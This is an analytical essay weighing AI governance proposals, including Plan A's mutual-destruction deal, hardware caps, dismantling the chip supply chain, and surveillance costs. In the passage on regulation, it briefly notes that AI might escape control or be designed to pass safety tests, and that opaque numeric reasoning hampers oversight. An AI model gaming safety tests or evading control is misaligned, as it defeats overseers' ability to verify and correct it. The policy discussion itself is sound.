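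One reviewer of Plan A doubts that speed is the main source of risk, and argues that it may matter more how much people know about controlling AI when the explosion starts. They would know more after several years under the deal. This argument is fair if the deal collapses in 2038, but weaker if it collapses in 2032, when the amount of hardware would already have multiplied and researchers would have had little time.

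### Destroying the data centres

Plan A deals with idle compute by ensuring that neither side could keep it if the deal collapsed. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. If either side broke the deal, both would lose the new hardware and fall back on reserves that matched what they had before the deal.

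Davidson doubts that a government would go through with this. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects to be struck in return. Under Plan A, the country that kept its word has to strike first. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy the American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, because otherwise the United States could soon rebuild.

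China might not gain much from the attack either. In 2040 it would have 20 percent of the world's computing power, and the United States would have 35 percent. The reserves are split 8 to 80 in the United States' favor, so the destruction would leave China with a tenth as much computing power as the United States, down from more than half. The United States might also have copied its new AI elsewhere before the attack.

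Davidson suggests that governments could programme highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres after a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but one false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy. Even a monitor that was wrong once in a million checks would be too unreliable if it made thousands of checks a day.

A less drastic option is to build less hardware, so that there is less to destroy. Plan A's large stock of compute would be fairly safe if governments could count on mutual destruction. If they can't, every additional data centre makes a collapse more dangerous. Since nobody can test the threat before relying on it, Davidson's worry is a strong argument for letting hardware grow more slowly than Plan A does, at least in the first few years.

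### Holding hardware still

Davidson leans towards starting with a plan in which governments ban new AI data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. A supporter of a similar plan thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could often gain 15 to 30 years by themselves, without any attempt to stop algorithmic progress.

The variant is also better for researchers' freedom. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that restricting hardware is by far the easiest approach to reconcile with the US Constitution and individual rights. Limits on software and publishing would require close surveillance of engineers and researchers. Plan A requires judging which new algorithms are too dangerous, and the variant would avoid many of those judgements. A FLOP limit can also apply equally to every company, whereas a licensing agency may favour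 established ones.

One of the AI Futures Project's two reasons for preferring to let hardware grow is safety. With plenty of computing power, developers can use less efficient designs that people understand better, such as large models that write out their reasoning in words. If computing power is scarce, they may turn to smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read. Davidson calls this a big drawback of the variant, though he adds that researchers will eventually have to learn to control such models.

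The other reason is that algorithms leak more easily. One of Plan A's authors estimates that if companies publish their research, a covert project could use about two thirds of the progress that comes from algorithms and data, but only a tenth of the progress that comes from larger training runs. Plan A aims for an equal mix of the two, so about 38 percent of all progress would leak. If nearly all progress came from algorithms, as in the variant, the share would approach 67 percent.

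By the same estimates, keeping the algorithms secret would reduce this to about 14 percent. But the secrecy he has in mind would require researchers and auditors to work in long-term isolation, with almost no outside communication. The public would learn next to nothing about whether the AI was safe. Guards would have to watch the researchers closely, so this variant would lose much of its advantage in freedom.

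As milder measures, Davidson proposes that developers could favour algorithms that work only at large scale, or design software that runs badly on any chips except their own. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many past improvements worked only at large scale, which is encouraging. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists as open questions how much a ban on large experiments would slow software progress and how to encourage methods that help only large projects.

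Davidson also argues that the variant keeps more options open. If software turns out to be the more dangerous route, governments can build more data centres later, but once the data centres exist, people will be very reluctant to give them up. That seems right about data centres, but the argument leaves out that software progress is even harder to reverse. A government can demolish a building, but it can't take an algorithm back from a covert project that already has it. The variant keeps options open only if the new algorithms stay secret or are useless without large amounts of hardware.

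The same Plan A author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent after ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50 percent after ten years of harsh, uniform compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the comparison is biased towards Plan A because it sets an excellent version of that plan against a crude cap. It also leaves out how likely each arrangement is to last. The team gives the deal only about an even chance of surviving ten years intact, and Plan A's extra hardware would do the most harm if the deal broke down.

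### Dismantling the chip supply chain

Krueger's proposal deals with idle compute most directly, by eliminating it. This is imaginable because so few companies can supply advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, with lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Governments would close or convert the factories, compensate the companies, and pay a generous price for any chips people handed in. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, about what the draft treaty assumes, buying 50 million would cost $1.5 trillion. Older chips are worth less than that, but the price would have to exceed what smugglers offered.

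To stop anyone from starting again, governments might need to watch people who had worked in the industry. Krueger accepts this but says it wouldn't require "anything approaching mass surveillance". That is plausible for the general public. TSMC and ASML together employ more than 100,000 people, but only some of them know enough to help rebuild a factory, and none could do it alone. A new factory would also need a large site, rare equipment and years of work, which are all easier to notice than a training run.

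The proposal would disrupt more than Krueger suggests, because TSMC's advanced factories also make the processors for phones and laptops. Krueger thinks consumers would mostly lose AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much lately. But governments would have to go back to older designs, or keep some factories open and inspect what they made. If those factories went on making good graphics cards, the problem of home computers would remain.

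The shutdown's other weakness is that a small secret project matters more when nobody else has much AI. One of Plan A's defenders imagines a project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, it would be far behind the legal companies and its owner would gain little from it. Under a shutdown, it might spend the 2030s making its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient while everyone else made no progress. By 2040 it could be a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow soon after.

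This objection is serious because 100,000 H100s running at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If algorithms were 10 to 100 times better, that would be equivalent to 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, far above any threshold in current law. But AI chips usually last only a few years. If the factories had really closed in 2030, a project in 2040 would be using very old machines and whatever spares it had hidden. It would also have far fewer researchers than the AI industry has now, and no new published work to borrow from if the ban covered research.

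The defender who raised this objection did not think it settled the matter, and said that dismantling the supply chain might be at least as good as Plan A. The comparison depends largely on how many chips governments could recover. A shutdown that missed 5,000 chips would be much safer than Plan A in this respect, but one that missed 500,000 could be more dangerous.

### Is stopping easier than regulating?

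Krueger argues that a shutdown would be easier to enforce than regulation, once governments had agreed to either. He sets aside the politics of reaching that agreement. Many people reject a shutdown as too difficult and propose regulation instead.

A ban on AI chips avoids nearly all the judgements required by an agreement that allows some AI. Under any such agreement, inspectors must separate permitted computing from forbidden computing, which gets harder as the list of permitted uses changes. The United States and China would also have to agree on safety tests, although no existing test can show that an AI won't escape control, and either side could design its AI to pass. Even a fixed list of approved models leaves a gap, because people can make an existing model more powerful without any training by giving it better tools.

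A shutdown also gives governments more time to respond. If the hardware already exists, a country can leave an agreement and start training the same day. Training a new model may take months, but adapting an existing one may take days. If the country first had to rebuild chip factories, other governments would have years to negotiate. Davidson's concern about rapid collapse also supports a shutdown.

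Krueger is right about enforcement but hasn't shown that stopping is easier overall. A commenter pointed out that he treats a country's reluctance to comply with regulation as an enforcement problem, but its reluctance to accept a shutdown as a political problem he can set aside. The same incentives cause both, since a country that expects great wealth from AI will resist closing its factories at least as strongly as it will resist inspections. The AI Futures Project makes a related objection, that governments would have less reason to keep a shutdown agreement without growth to share.

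Krueger's best answer is that waiting makes everything harder. As chips spread and AI becomes cheaper to build, governments may gradually tighten surveillance until they are watching everyone, or a disaster may frighten them into bombing data centres. Dismantling the supply chain in 2027 would leave fewer hidden chips and weaker freely available models than dismantling it in 2032.

### Which package would watch people least?

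One of Plan A's authors claims that surveillance would be worse under every alternative to it except a shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained and used it. He argues that this would make it easier for a government or company to abuse its power.

That argument about who holds power is reasonable, but a plan can spread power widely and still collect a great deal of information. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that devices for tapping data-centre networks and shutting down chips would strengthen the state, and that Plan A's checks are designed to catch countries that break the deal, not governments that abuse it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the US government can already see what happens in data centres, and that the president can already take control of a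 company under emergency laws. The taps would let the public and other governments see more of what only the US government can see now.

The reply holds for training code, which Plan A would publish, but it is weaker for what people ask an AI. At present the government can compel a company to hand over records when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing. A permanent tap would let officials get the same information without going through the company, so an official who wanted to misuse it would face fewer obstacles.

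Plan A's promise not to store conversations also covers only a small part of AI use. According to one critic, it would apply in full to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and partially to another 100 million, while up to 100 billion would run with no such promise. With a small model, 100,000 H100s could process about 20,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, which is plenty for ordinary conversation. But a business, newspaper or political campaign that needed stronger AI would have to use machines that keep records. The author who defended the plan said it could work with a much larger protected share. If so, raising that share would be one of the easiest ways to improve the plan.

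A shutdown could avoid this problem entirely, because there would be few AI conversations to read, but only if it restricted hardware and not research. The AI Futures Project's version also bans AI research. The project imagines that computer scientists would come to see such research as taboo, as biologists see human cloning, and that progress would become at least ten times slower. One reviewer expects that enforcing the ban would instead take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be unclear. Krueger's plan relies on getting rid of chips, so it could leave researchers mostly alone for as long as old hardware was too weak to use their ideas.

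Packages also differ in whose hardware a government can switch off. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports that Buterin prefers arrangements in which any of a few governments can stop everyone's AI, including its own, to those in which a government can cut off people it dislikes and exempt itself. Plan A's mutual destruction is closer to the first kind. Similarly, where hardware is limited, a rule that caps everyone's computing power equally is harder to abuse than one that lets officials decide who may rent a machine from a cloud provider.

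### Choosing before anyone knows

Whether any of these packages is worth its drawbacks depends largely on how soon superintelligence would arrive without it. If superintelligence is decades away, a shutdown would destroy a valuable industry for little benefit, and even Plan A would be a mistake. If it could arrive by 2030, a few years of higher chip prices and more inspections seem a small burden. Buterin, who is not sure of either timeline, calls every plan he has seen for the shorter one naive.

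He therefore recommends work useful in both. His list includes cryptography, secure and openly designed hardware, software mathematically proven to work correctly, protection against pandemics, secure food supplies, and better ways for the public to establish what is true. Some of these would also directly help inspectors. Open hardware would make it easier for rival states to trust the same measuring device, and better cryptography could let them check a data centre without reading its customers' data.

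Defences would also reduce the amount of hardware governments had to restrict or watch, as long as the danger came from people misusing fairly ordinary AI. Mowshowitz agrees that defences are good investments but thinks they would not be enough against superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wants both defences and controls on hardware, and *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* asks for a detailed plan to spend $100 trillion on defences in the mid-2030s. Work on the cheaper parts could start without anyone accepting Plan A.

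Buterin would have both sides agree in advance on what would trigger the expensive restrictions. His examples include high unemployment, extreme pandemics and an event involving swarms of killer drones, and enough of these would have to happen within a set time. Sceptics could accept this because they expect none of these events to happen, as could worried people, who expect that they will. Afterwards, one side would have a stronger claim to have been right.

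Even if people kept to the bargain, which Mowshowitz doubts, the example triggers could come too late. Businesses adopt AI slowly, so an AI company could automate its own research long before a quarter of workers lost their jobs. Governments need about a year's notice to install even simple traffic limits in data centres, so a useful trigger would have to come at least a year before the limits were needed. One such trigger might be a measured jump in how fast AI is improving AI, but outsiders would need regular access to the companies' data to detect it.

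Waiting for a trigger also makes the later monitoring harder. If a covert project needs 500,000 H100-equivalents, the share of the world's stock that inspectors could lose track of before such a project became possible fell from about 2.5 percent to 1 percent during 2026. Governments could reduce this problem by registering chips now and leaving the restrictions until later. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* recommends steps like this, which are cheap and reversible but make decisive action possible. A register would not restrict anyone's use of AI, and governments could delete it if the triggers never came.
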